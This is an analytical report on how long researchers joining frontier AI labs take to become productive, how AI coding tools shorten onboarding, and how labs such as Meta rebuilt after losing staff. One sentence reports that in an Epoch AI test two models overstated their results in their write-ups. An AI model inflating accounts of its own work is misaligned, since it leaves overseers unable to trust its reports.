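An experienced researcher who joins from a rival lab probably needs three months to a year to become fully productive. A new PhD graduate may need one to three years to do the same job. These are rough estimates, because frontier labs don't seem to have published figures on how quickly their researchers become productive. The best available evidence comes from software developers, financial analysts and small German firms, along with a few AI researchers whose first work at a new lab has a known date.

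### What a recruit knows and has to learn

Researchers who change labs keep their programming skills and their understanding of published methods and the mathematics of training. Their judgment about experiments mostly carries over too. Someone who has watched dozens of training runs go wrong can often recognise the early signs of failure in the next one.

Researchers hired from another lab lose much of what made them productive there, because the new lab's code, data and chips are unfamiliar. They also have to find out who allocates computing time and whose approval they need before changing the main training run.

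The history of failed experiments may take longest to learn, because labs seldom publish it and staff don't always write it down. TianPan.co's *The Onboarding Gap* describes a similar problem at companies that build products on top of AI models. An odd-looking filter may exist only because an earlier model leaked personal data, and a newcomer can't work that out by reading the code. The article estimates, without giving data, that an experienced engineer takes about three months to be trusted with such a system, compared with about three weeks for ordinary software. A frontier lab probably has far more undocumented history than these companies do.

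A recruit from a rival lab also knows what failed there. This could keep the new lab from repeating an expensive mistake, although trade-secret law limits what the recruit may share.

### Experienced recruits and new graduates

An experienced recruit mainly has to learn how the new lab works, while a new graduate also has to learn how to train very large models, which few universities can afford to do. David Luan estimates that people need three or four years to reach the front of the field, which gives some idea of how long it takes to learn this.

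Research on software developers suggests a similar period. Zhou and Mockus found that developers took three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project, a result from earlier work that they cite in *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data* (2014). Newcomers can do useful work on less central tasks long before that. A graduate might run evaluations within weeks, but a lab wouldn't let them choose the next model's design.

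Experience seems to help much less with getting started. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, by Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, covers eight Microsoft product groups with several thousand developers. The researchers measured how long newcomers took to make their first contribution to the shared code and how long they took to match the typical output of existing staff.

Developers with more than three years' experience took about 20% longer than those fresh from university to make their first contribution. They took about 6% longer to match their colleagues in lines of code changed and 22% longer to match them in files changed. Managers may have given the experienced developers harder problems, and these measures don't capture good decisions. Still, the results suggest that a lab shouldn't expect a senior recruit to produce more than a graduate in the first few weeks.

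Early activity can be a misleading sign of productivity. In the Microsoft study, newcomers matched their colleagues' number of contributions in roughly half the time it took them to match the number of files their colleagues worked on. Those who contributed early didn't reliably reach full output sooner. Microsoft withheld the actual durations, so the study doesn't give these times in months.

According to DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, Google surveyed more than 3,000 engineers to check its measures of ramp-up, and found that switching to remote onboarding during the pandemic added three to six weeks to ramp-up time. A delay that long suggests that engineers normally take more than a few weeks to become productive.

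Engineers at both companies complained of poor documentation and said having a mentor helped. The Google engineers also had trouble finding the right expert to ask.

### Star analysts who changed employers

The best-known research on whether top performers stay successful after changing employers concerns Wall Street. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Analysts counted as stars if *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked them among the best in their industry, based on votes by professional money managers.

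Analysts are a good test of how changing employers affects performance because little else changes when they move. Most stay in New York, cover the same companies and serve the same clients. Even so, 46% of those who switched banks did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

The fall depended heavily on where they went. The table combines the proportions that Groysberg and colleagues reported with results from a later paper by Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, *Can They Take It With Them?*

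| Type of move | Share of analysts who moved | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Between banks with similar resources | 57% | Fell for two years |
| From one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one | About 25% | Fell the most |
| From a smaller bank to one of the six biggest | 18% | No significant fall |

Analysts who brought colleagues with them also had no significant fall in performance in the short or long term. This fits the evidence that buying a whole team preserves working relationships.

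Analysts who moved alone lost support they had hardly noticed. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. An AI researcher who leaves a lab with good tools for launching experiments could have a similar experience.

A move between two leading labs most resembles a move between similar banks. If a researcher's output fell by 20% for two years, the lab would lose nearly five months of work. But the 20% is an average for all moves, so output may have fallen less after moves between similar banks.

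AI researchers could lose more from a move than analysts did, because they depend more on colleagues. Groysberg has said that stars in collaborative jobs have particular trouble after a move, according to Image Reports. But AI methods change so fast that some of what a newcomer missed will soon be obsolete. Client votes for analysts may also recover more slowly than their work, since the votes partly measure reputation.

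Hwang, Liberti and Sturgess doubt that analysts lose so much. In *On the Performance of Financial Analysts* (2013), they argue that data on job changes are misleading because most moves are promotions or demotions. If a bank hires an analyst whose performance is already declining, the rest of the decline may be blamed on the bank.

One study examined 87 mergers of brokerage firms, which changed analysts' working conditions without anyone choosing to move. It compared the accuracy of each analyst's profit forecasts for the same company before and after the merger, using analysts at other firms as a control group. On average, the mergers made almost no difference to accuracy after an adjustment for reduced competition among brokers. The study concluded that most of an analyst's performance depends on the analyst rather than the firm.

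Hwang and colleagues' test is fairer in one way but less relevant to researchers who resign. An analyst whose firm merges can keep working with many of the same people, but a researcher who resigns usually can't. The test also measured forecasts, which one person can make largely alone, whereas training a frontier model takes a team. Still, the results suggest that 20% is too high an estimate of lost individual skill.

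Studies disagree about how hiring a star affects the star's new colleagues. Groysberg and colleagues reported that it often caused resentment and lowered the group's performance for several years. *Peer Effects Among Financial Analysts*, by Do and Zhang, used data from 1994 to 2017 and found that after a star arrived, existing analysts' forecasts became 5.6% more accurate and their odds of becoming stars themselves rose by 33%. The odds rose more for inexperienced analysts (50%) than for experienced ones (23%).

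If the same is true at AI labs, a senior recruit may help junior colleagues before producing much work of their own. Measuring only the recruit's own output would make the ramp-up look slower than it is.

### How German firms replaced workers who died

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) follows firms that lost a worker, whereas the analyst studies follow workers who move. It uses German social security records to find about 34,000 workers who died unexpectedly, and matches each worker's firm with a similar one where nobody died that year. Because the deaths were unrelated to how the firms were doing, the comparison shows the effect of losing one worker.

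The firms had between 3 and 30 full-time employees. At the first yearly count, on average about six months after the death, they had 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms. The gap was 0.12 a year later and indistinguishable from zero after that. The firms made 0.40 extra hires in the first year, 0.23 in the second and 0.08 in the third.

The extra hires add up to less than one per death, partly because some of the workers who died would have left anyway. The firms also tried harder to keep their remaining workers, who earned about 0.6% more in the following year and were slightly more likely to stay. If a newcomer had been a perfect substitute for the worker who died, the firms would have had no reason to pay existing staff more.

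Jäger and colleagues used an economic model to infer the cost of replacing a worker from how firms behaved. Their estimates ranged from 65% to 278% of the worker's annual salary, much more than the one month's pay typically found in surveys of employers. The cost includes everything that makes an outsider worth less than an insider, such as recruitment, training and the risk of a bad match. If the cost were entirely lost work, and a worker's output were worth exactly their salary, even the low estimate would equal nearly eight months of work.

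The evidence on specialists is fairly weak. In the model, replacement costs are about twice as high where few local workers share the dead worker's occupation. But the underlying differences in colleagues' pay were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

Another result may be more relevant to AI labs. When a manager or highly skilled worker died, colleagues in other occupations tended to earn less, which suggests that they had become less productive, though these estimates are also imprecise. Likewise, if the engineer who keeps a lab's chips running leaves, researchers who have never written code for a chip may get less done.

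Frontier labs are very different from these firms. The average worker who died was 46, had apprenticeship-level education and earned about €32,000 a year. A lab can offer far more money, and it has other people who do similar work. The study has no data on output, so it can't show how long the replacements took to become productive. But it does show that outsiders are poor short-term substitutes, even in jobs that are much more common than training AI models.

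The workers who died in the German cases had been with their firms for about nine years. At a lab that has doubled in size within a year, the typical researcher has had little time to build up irreplaceable knowledge. The few who have been there since the early models probably have far more of it, so losing one of them would be more like the German cases.

### Brooks's law and the cost of training newcomers

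New recruits also take up the time of the people who train them. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, added programmers to the project when it fell behind and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he stated what became known as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to the Wikipedia article *Brooks's law*.

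The reasoning behind Brooks' law is that newcomers need information only the current team has, and the team can't explain the project and work on it at the same time. The Shape of Code's *How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (2014) treats the lost time as an investment that the team recovers once the newcomers are trained.

Suppose a team of 20 researchers loses five and hires five replacements, who start on the same day. Each newcomer does no useful work in the first month, 20% of a full workload in the second, 40% in the third, and so on up to 100% in the sixth. Helping each newcomer takes 40% of one colleague's time in the first month, then 30%, 20% and 10%, and nothing after that. The table gives the results in researcher-months, the work that one fully productive researcher does in a month.

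| Month | Newcomers' work | Time spent helping them | Team's output | Total gain or loss so far, compared with not hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 14.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 16 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 17.5 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 19 | +5 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 20 | +10 |

Without hiring, the 15 remaining researchers would produce 15 researcher-months of work a month. With the new hires, the team produces less than that for the first two months and makes up the loss by the end of the fourth month. If the lab had to finish a model within three months, it would do better to delay hiring.

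Over the six months, the team produces 100 researcher-months of work instead of the 120 it would have produced at full strength. The newcomers' slow start accounts for 15 of the missing 20, and the time spent helping them accounts for the other five. If the newcomers were graduates who took twice as long over each step, the team would be behind until the eighth month.

The burden also falls unevenly. If only five of the remaining 15 knew the training code well enough to teach it, each would lose 40% of their time in the first month. Those five would probably be the people the lab most needed on the training run.

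The evidence for Brooks's law is mixed. A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM calls it a platitude that research has refuted, and points out that Brooks was writing only about projects that were already late. QSM, a company that keeps a database of software projects, found that large projects with big teams did not take notably longer than average, but cost more and had more defects. In AI training, a defect that nobody notices for weeks could waste a lot of computing time.

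The labs' growth is further evidence against a strict version of the law. Zeki Data estimated that Anthropic's research and engineering staff was growing by 152% a year. At that rate, at least 60% of them had been there for less than a year, yet Anthropic still released some of the world's best models. Either newcomers become useful quickly or the company divides its work so that they don't slow down the main training run. But Anthropic was adding people to a healthy organisation, which is easier than rebuilding one after the people who would train new hires have left.

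### Researchers whose first work has a known date

Some senior recruits have contributed to a major model within months of joining. The table lists four moves and the first prominent release associated with each person after the move. Where only the year of joining is known, the time from joining to release is shown as a range.

| Researcher and new employer | Joined | First prominent release | Gap |
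|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, OpenAI | 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 to 16 months |
| Noam Shazeer, Google | August 2024 | Gemini 2.0, December 2024 | 4 months |
| Zhou Chang, ByteDance | 2024 | Seedance 1.0, June 2025 | 6 to 17 months |
| Andrew Tulloch, Meta | October 2025 | Muse assistant, September 2026 | 11 months |

Shazeer's four months were probably unusually quick, because he already knew Google and brought colleagues with him. Google must also have done much of the work on Gemini 2.0 before he arrived. Tulloch also already knew Meta, and the reports of his departure don't describe what he contributed to Muse.

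A release date depends on the lab's schedule as much as on the recruit. Someone who joins a month before a launch may get credit for one late improvement, while someone who joins a month after it could do excellent work for a year before the public sees any of it. The gaps between joining and release therefore don't measure ramp-up time, but they make it unlikely that the best recruits need several years before they can contribute at all.

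Successful recruits are also overrepresented, because journalists write about researchers who helped build famous models and rarely about those who spent a year on a project that the lab cancelled. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026), an automatically compiled list, contains 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers between five leading labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. Finding the first credited work of all 31, and counting those who had none, would give a fairer picture than four well-known cases.

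Some recruits leave before the lab gets much benefit. Among the star analysts, 36% left their new bank within three years and another 29% within the next two. AI researchers can leave even sooner. Tulloch left Meta after eleven months. If a recruit who stays that long takes six months to reach full output, improving at a steady rate, the lab gets the equivalent of about eight months of full work and then has to train someone else.

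## How far does AI shorten the ramp-up?

AI tools probably shorten a new researcher's ramp-up by a few weeks. Without them, it takes three months to a year. The tools help most with learning where things are in the code, how to run it and why someone wrote it that way. Companies that have measured the effect report that new software engineers submit their first changes in about half the time or less. Learning to make good decisions about experiments probably takes much longer, and no lab seems to have published figures on how soon new researchers start to do so.

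### How newcomers use AI

New technical staff at Anthropic install Claude Code, the company's coding agent, on their first day and start asking it about the code. Newcomers used to ask colleagues these questions, which slowed the whole team down. Boris Cherny, who created the tool, described the change in Anthropic's conference talk *Mastering Claude Code in 30 minutes*.

The agent finds answers by searching the code and reading relevant files. It can also read the version history, which lists every change, who made it and often why. Cherny gave the example of a function with 15 oddly named inputs. The agent can find the changes that introduced them, read the linked discussions, and summarise the reasons.

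AI also does much of the setup that new engineers need before they can run anything. Installing the right software and finding the right instructions has often delayed them for days or weeks. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool called FirstMate that automates this work.

A newly hired researcher can also use an AI agent to search old experiments. If they want to filter the training data differently, they could ask the agent which earlier runs used a similar filter, what settings they used and how they scored. This works only if the lab kept those details in files that the agent can read.

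Newcomers can also submit AI-written code long before they could have written it themselves. Fung (2026), who directs engineering for the Claude Code team, reports in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that new engineers on the team ship real code within their first week. Fung had not seen a change made without Claude's help in about four months.

### What companies have measured

Most of the figures count pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that developers submit for review. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* compares new hires at six multinational companies by how often they used AI. DX's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026) follows daily AI users at 400 companies. DX sells this kind of measurement to employers, so it benefits from their interest in the results.

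| Measure | Earlier, or without AI | Later, or with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to tenth pull request, six multinationals | 91 | 49 (daily use) | DX |
| Days to tenth pull request, daily AI users at 400 companies | 39 (late 2025) | 33 (early 2026) | DX |
| Time to first pull request at Microsoft, with FirstMate | Not given | 65% shorter | Houck and colleagues |
| Technical onboarding at Anthropic | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 days | Cherny's talk |

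At the six multinationals, new hires who used AI weekly took 73.5 days and those who used it monthly took 84. More frequent use went with a faster start, which is consistent with AI shortening the ramp-up, but employees were not randomly assigned to levels of use. Daily users may have been more motivated, or may have joined teams with tidier code. A slow start could also reduce AI use, since someone who waits six weeks for access to the code has little reason to use a coding tool every day.

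DX's figures also suggest that the time to a tenth pull request reflects how often people submit them more than how fast they learn. After the onboarding period, daily AI users submitted 1.3 pull requests a week and non-users 0.65. At those rates, ten pull requests would take AI users 54 days and non-users 108, even with nothing left to learn. New hires took 49 and 91 days. AI users seem to submit pull requests about twice as often as non-users both during and after onboarding.

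The fall from 39 to 33 days avoids some of these problems because it compares daily users with daily users. Still, that six-day fall is smaller than the difference between groups of companies. In the quarter when daily users at the 400 companies averaged 39 days, DX reported 49 for the six multinationals. DX acknowledges that the measure doesn't capture the quality of the changes, how much rework they cause or how well new hires understand the system.

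Microsoft's 65% is harder to judge, because Houck and colleagues give no sample size or comparison group for FirstMate. They give more detail about an experiment that didn't depend on AI, in which an organisation of about 4,000 developers gave some new hires a trivial first task. These recruits submitted their first pull request 30% sooner, and over their first year they submitted 23% more pull requests than a control group. In interviews, the recruits said the task had taught them the tools and how the team worked. A lab could get some of the benefit of an early start by choosing easier first tasks.

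Cherny's figures are the only ones from a frontier lab. He gave the talk at Anthropic's developer conference on 22 May 2025 (Morelli, *Anthropic just dropped its Claude Code workshop tapes*, 2026). He was promoting Claude Code and didn't explain how anyone had measured the change. A year later he put the ramp-up at roughly two days, according to WorkOS's *Key takeaways from Boris Cherny on building Claude Code* (2026).

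He was evidently talking about orientation, since few people master a frontier lab's systems in three weeks, let alone two days. By his figures, Claude Code saves a newcomer about two weeks, which is about 8% of the ramp-up for a researcher who would otherwise need six months to become fully productive.

Faster coding also affects only part of the job. Houck and colleagues cite research that found the average developer spends about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25% to 30% including testing and debugging. That research predates today's agents. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 95 engineers twice, in October 2024 and April 2025. Most reported spending less time writing code, and their attention had shifted towards directing the AI and checking its output. A newcomer can get an AI to write a change on the first day, but needs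 to know the system to tell whether the change is right.

### Do newcomers or veterans gain more?

*LACY* (Kara, İsmail and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI tools do more for people who already know a codebase. It reports that in a study by Kumar and colleagues, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), experienced contributors offered expert insights 70% of the time when working with an AI tool, compared with 48% for less experienced ones.

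This is weak evidence about newcomers. The percentages measure how often people brought expertise to the work, not how much the tool helped them. All 19 developers in the study worked on code they had contributed to before, and most had never used a coding agent. Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from so few people.

Other evidence suggests that AI saves newcomers more time than it saves experienced developers. In an analysis of more than 20,000 developers, DX found that new hires who used AI daily merged changes up to 55% faster than experienced colleagues who used it less. Vella and Blincoe describe a randomised trial in which AI tools made developers 19% slower, although the developers believed they had worked 20% faster. These developers were experienced and knew the code well, so they had little to look up. The tools in that trial are now well out of date.

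A newcomer who works faster with AI may still produce worse work than a veteran. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) covers 6,819 pull requests that coding agents wrote and software projects accepted. Core developers, who do most of a project's work, got a larger share of their agents' changes merged. Occasional contributors tended to merge changes even when the checks were incomplete. At a frontier lab, an unchecked change to the training code could spoil a run that costs millions of dollars.

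### What people learn when AI does the work

The best test of whether AI helps people learn comes from Anthropic's research programme. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers, most with at least four years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

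The AI group scored 17% lower. It was not significantly faster on average either, partly because some developers spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was in debugging. Developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
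|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

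The people who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the assistant write everything, and scored 26 percentage points higher. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask questions. But the pattern supports Anthropic's practice of having new hires ask about the code before they edit it.

The trial lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer agents, which do more of the work unprompted. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles also did worse once they had to work without it. They asked for help more often when it was easier to ask.

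Practising with AI may slow learning less for frontier labs' recruits than for most people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of practising with AI tended to improve more slowly. The study found no such link among users who had competed in the leading international contests, the sort of people labs like to hire. It is observational, so it can't show that elite programmers use AI in a way that protects their skills.

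Some engineers doubt that losing skills to AI matters, because they don't expect to work without it again. In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), one engineer said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day return to its old form. That argument is fair for typing code but less convincing for diagnosing a training run that has started to go wrong, because somebody has to notice when the AI's explanation is mistaken. Several Anthropic engineers worried that relying on Claude could erode the skills they need to supervise it.

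### Fewer questions for colleagues

AI may save more time for a lab's existing researchers than for its new hires. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Employees had begun to ask Claude first when they had questions they used to ask each other. One sent it 80% to 90% of their questions. Another relied on teammates 80% less, but described the remaining 20% as crucial.

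AI could cut the output a team loses during ramp-up by about a third. In the earlier example of a 20-person team with five new members, colleagues spent five researcher-months helping them, and the team fell 20 researcher-months short of its full output over six months. If AI answered 80% of the newcomers' questions, it would save four researcher-months, and if it also gave each of them a two-week head start, it would save another two and a half. The shortfall would then be 13.5 researcher-months. The 80% is generous, though, because it comes from one enthusiastic user's estimate, and the answers in the study were not anonymous.

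Newcomers who rely on AI have less contact with colleagues and miss things they used to learn by chance. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that junior colleagues came by less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. Others missed the accidental learning. Searching documents and code for the cause of a fault also teaches people how the rest of the system works, but Claude often finds the fault directly.

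AI also can't easily help people who don't know what to ask. Kara and colleagues surveyed five developers who were about to take over an unfamiliar program at Beko, a home-appliance manufacturer. Four were reluctant to interrupt colleagues, and four were unsure what to ask. An AI tool lets newcomers ask questions without interrupting anyone, but a good mentor helps those who don't know what to ask by bringing up problems before they run into them.

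### Why written records matter more when people leave

An AI tool can pass on only what someone wrote down and what it can work out from the code. A newcomer can fill a gap in the records with one conversation if the person who wrote the code still works at the lab, but may have to repeat an experiment to find the answer if that person has left.

Beko had this problem with a program from 2007 that sends the company's payments to its banks. The program had no documentation, and the only two engineers who understood it well had since become managers. Beko's staff already used AI coding tools, but its IT director said that only about a fifth of the code handled the critical business logic and "AI cannot tell you which 20%".

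Kara and colleagues built a system that produces guided tours of a codebase, in which each step highlights a piece of code and explains it. To test how much an expert's knowledge adds, they had five developers each take one tour that AI had drafted and an expert had edited, and another that AI had written alone. The developers scored 83% on a quiz after the edited tour and 57% after the AI-only tour.

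The gap may be smaller than it looks. The expert who prepared the tours also prepared the quizzes, so the quizzes could have favoured the material in those tours. A second expert rated the developers' spoken explanations without knowing which kind of tour they had taken, and gave them 79% after the expert's tours and 76.8% after the AI's. AI alone apparently gave them a good general picture of the program. With only five developers, both results are imprecise.

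A lab's experiment records can have similar gaps. Suppose a researcher tried a new mix of training data, dropped it after one run and later left the company. The researcher suspected a faulty chip and meant to try again, but didn't add a sentence saying so to the log, which contains only the settings and the disappointing score. Without that sentence, an AI tool that searches the log will correctly report that the mix did badly, and the newcomer will abandon a promising idea.

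Anthropic's engineers run into the same limit even before any colleagues leave. One described a "cold start problem" in which Claude lacks much of what the engineer knows about how the team's code works, and explaining it can take longer than doing the task. A newcomer who replaces that engineer also lacks this knowledge and has no one to explain it.

Researchers who work through AI agents may improve a lab's records without trying to. When a researcher tells an agent what to test, reads the results and asks for changes, the transcript records the whole process, including the failures. Anthropic analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts for its staff study, so labs can evidently collect them on a large scale. If a lab keeps the transcripts and lets newcomers search them, they could preserve reasoning that used to be lost when a researcher resigned, though they would still omit decisions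 made in informal conversation.

Other new habits could make the records worse. Fung's team now plans less through design documents and more through prototypes and discussions attached to pull requests. An agent can find those discussions because they stay next to the code, but a prototype doesn't show which alternatives the team rejected. And when people stop explaining things to one another, fewer of them share each piece of unwritten knowledge, so the team can lose it when one person resigns.

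Recording what experts know doesn't have to take long. Beko's system can turn a spoken explanation into a tour while the expert is helping a colleague, and both experts who used it found that making tours took less time than meeting newcomers. But a lab has to do this before its researchers resign, because two weeks' notice is very little time to explain years of experiments.

### Can AI fill the vacancy itself?

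If AI could do the departed researcher's work, the lab wouldn't need to train a replacement. It can already do a lot of the engineering. Anthropic researcher Erik Schluntz said his team added a 22,000-line change, mostly written by Claude, to the company's reinforcement learning code. According to Morelli, the work would have taken two weeks by hand, and Claude finished the implementation in about a day.

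This was possible because people who knew the system spent days working out what the change had to do, confined it largely to code that nothing else depended on, and designed tests that would reveal a failure. If they had left, Claude would not have had these instructions.

Google DeepMind reported a similar experience in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress.

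AI made the remaining 12% of changes alone, but it was already doing so before anyone left. Those changes are therefore part of the output DeepMind would be trying to restore, and they don't show that it could lose 12% of its researchers without losing output. To cover a vacancy, AI would have to take on work the departed researcher had been doing. The colleagues who stay can start more agents, but they also have to check their output. Fung says that checking, code review and security now hold the Claude Code team back more than writing code does.

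AI does much worse when it has to come up with the research idea. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also from October 2026, two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

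Epoch AI's test is closer to the work of a senior researcher than DeepMind's count of code changes, but it covers a single problem. In November, Epoch AI published a broader test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which used tasks from its staff's work. On every task, all six recent models tested fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models showed poor research taste by reusing existing ideas, relying on their first attempts and struggling to pick out the important findings.

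DeepMind's leadership has since become more optimistic. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI systems had helped improve their successors, and that this was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). DeepMind had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

This is hard to reconcile with the October report, which found no significant speed-up. The later releases may have produced one, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing better models, while the report measured the pace of progress. He also had new products to promote. The AI systems were working with DeepMind's researchers on model designs, settings and training data, and Kavukcuoglu said humans would keep overseeing the process. If AI makes a researcher more productive, the lab also loses more when that researcher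 leaves.

For now, AI changes which departures hurt a lab most. Fung puts less weight on output when hiring, because the models supply it, and looks for people with product sense or deep knowledge of computer systems. A lab that loses a fast programmer can probably cover much of the work with agents within days, but agents can't replace the person who decides which experiments deserve the computing budget.

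That could change quickly. WorkOS reports that Cherny has hundreds of copies of Claude reading user feedback and proposing product ideas. He said that most of the ideas were bad, but that he expected most to be good within months. Research ideas will probably take longer to improve, because a team can test a product idea in an afternoon, while a bad idea for a training run can use weeks of computing time.

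## How quickly have labs rebuilt after losing staff or replacing teams?

Since mid-2025, Meta, xAI and Google have each had to train new models without some of the people who led their earlier work. Meta released a model close to the best then available about ten months after it created a new AI division. xAI did so three and a half months after the last of its co-founders left, and Google did so less than two months after its chief scientist resigned.

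xAI and Google can't have replaced those people and trained a new model from the beginning in so little time. Their releases must owe a lot to work that was already under way, which makes later models a better test. By November 2026 Google was still near the front, while Meta and xAI had slipped back.

### How to measure the gap

The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, which combines results in knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Scores from different months aren't comparable, because the company keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones. Meta's Muse Spark scored 52 when it came out in April 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) lists the same model at 43 in July.

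A lab's distance from the leader on a given day is a fairer measure, though changing the tests can alter that too. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the fifth version of the index, in which tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the weight. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download, widened from 3 points to 12.

Another measure of how far a lab is behind is the age of the rival model it has matched. If xAI's August model equals one that OpenAI released in July, xAI is about a month behind. Harder tests distort this comparison less because both models take the same ones.

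All of these measures depend on benchmarks, which developers can train for. Epoch AI warns that this can lead its own index to overestimate some models. After releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta admitted that it had used special unreleased versions of the model to raise some of its published scores, according to *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026).

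### Meta's new division

Meta began rebuilding because Llama 4 had disappointed users, not because staff had walked out. The model's Maverick version scored only 18 on the index then in use. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, and the two men began recruiting from rival labs.

Wang wrote in April 2026 that Meta had rebuilt its AI systems from scratch nine months earlier, with "new infrastructure, new architecture, new data pipelines". That puts the start of the technical work at about July 2025, when many of the new team's recruits were still arriving.

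The rebuild did not go smoothly. The Next Web reported that early in 2026 Meta delayed the new model, then known internally as Avocado, because it fell short of rivals in the company's own tests of reasoning, coding and writing. In March Meta created another AI engineering group, under Maher Saba, outside Wang's division. Kahn writes that many observers saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. Fortune (2026) reported that staff felt "whiplashed" by the changes.

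Meta released the model as Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It scored 52, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (57), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (57) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (53). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) concluded that Meta had essentially closed the gap in one release.

Epoch AI's separate index supports this. Meta's Muse Spark scores 155.1, and Claude Opus 4.7, which came out around the same time, scores 156.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so leading models gained about 1.4 points a month between those releases. At that rate, Meta's deficit of 1.1 points equals about three weeks of progress. But Epoch AI's range for Muse Spark runs from 151.5 to 163.7, so the model could have been a few months behind or well ahead.

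The recovery was also uneven. Muse Spark beat its main rivals on a hard test of medical questions, after Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on the training data. But it scored 1,427 on a test of real office tasks, compared with 1,676 for GPT-5.4. This suggests that Meta could buy expert medical data sooner than it could learn to train good agents.

Muse Spark was also small by design. Meta used it to check its methods before spending more on bigger models, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) mentioned that larger ones were already in development. Meta therefore took nine months to build a new set of tools and show that they worked on a small model, and longer to produce a flagship.

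Over the next five months Meta released three updates:

- **July.** Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, nine points behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It equalled GPT-5.4, which had been out since before Muse Spark.
- **August.** Muse Spark 1.2 closed about half of the distance between the July model and the September one.
- **September.** Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then about eight weeks old. A version in limited preview reached 62, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported, when Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66.

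The larger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, followed on 12 October. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the overhaul began fourteen months earlier, and Meta trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

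Two weeks later, Meta looked much weaker on the new version of the index. OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full must have scored 50 or less. That put it at least eight points behind Opus 5.5, although neither model had changed.

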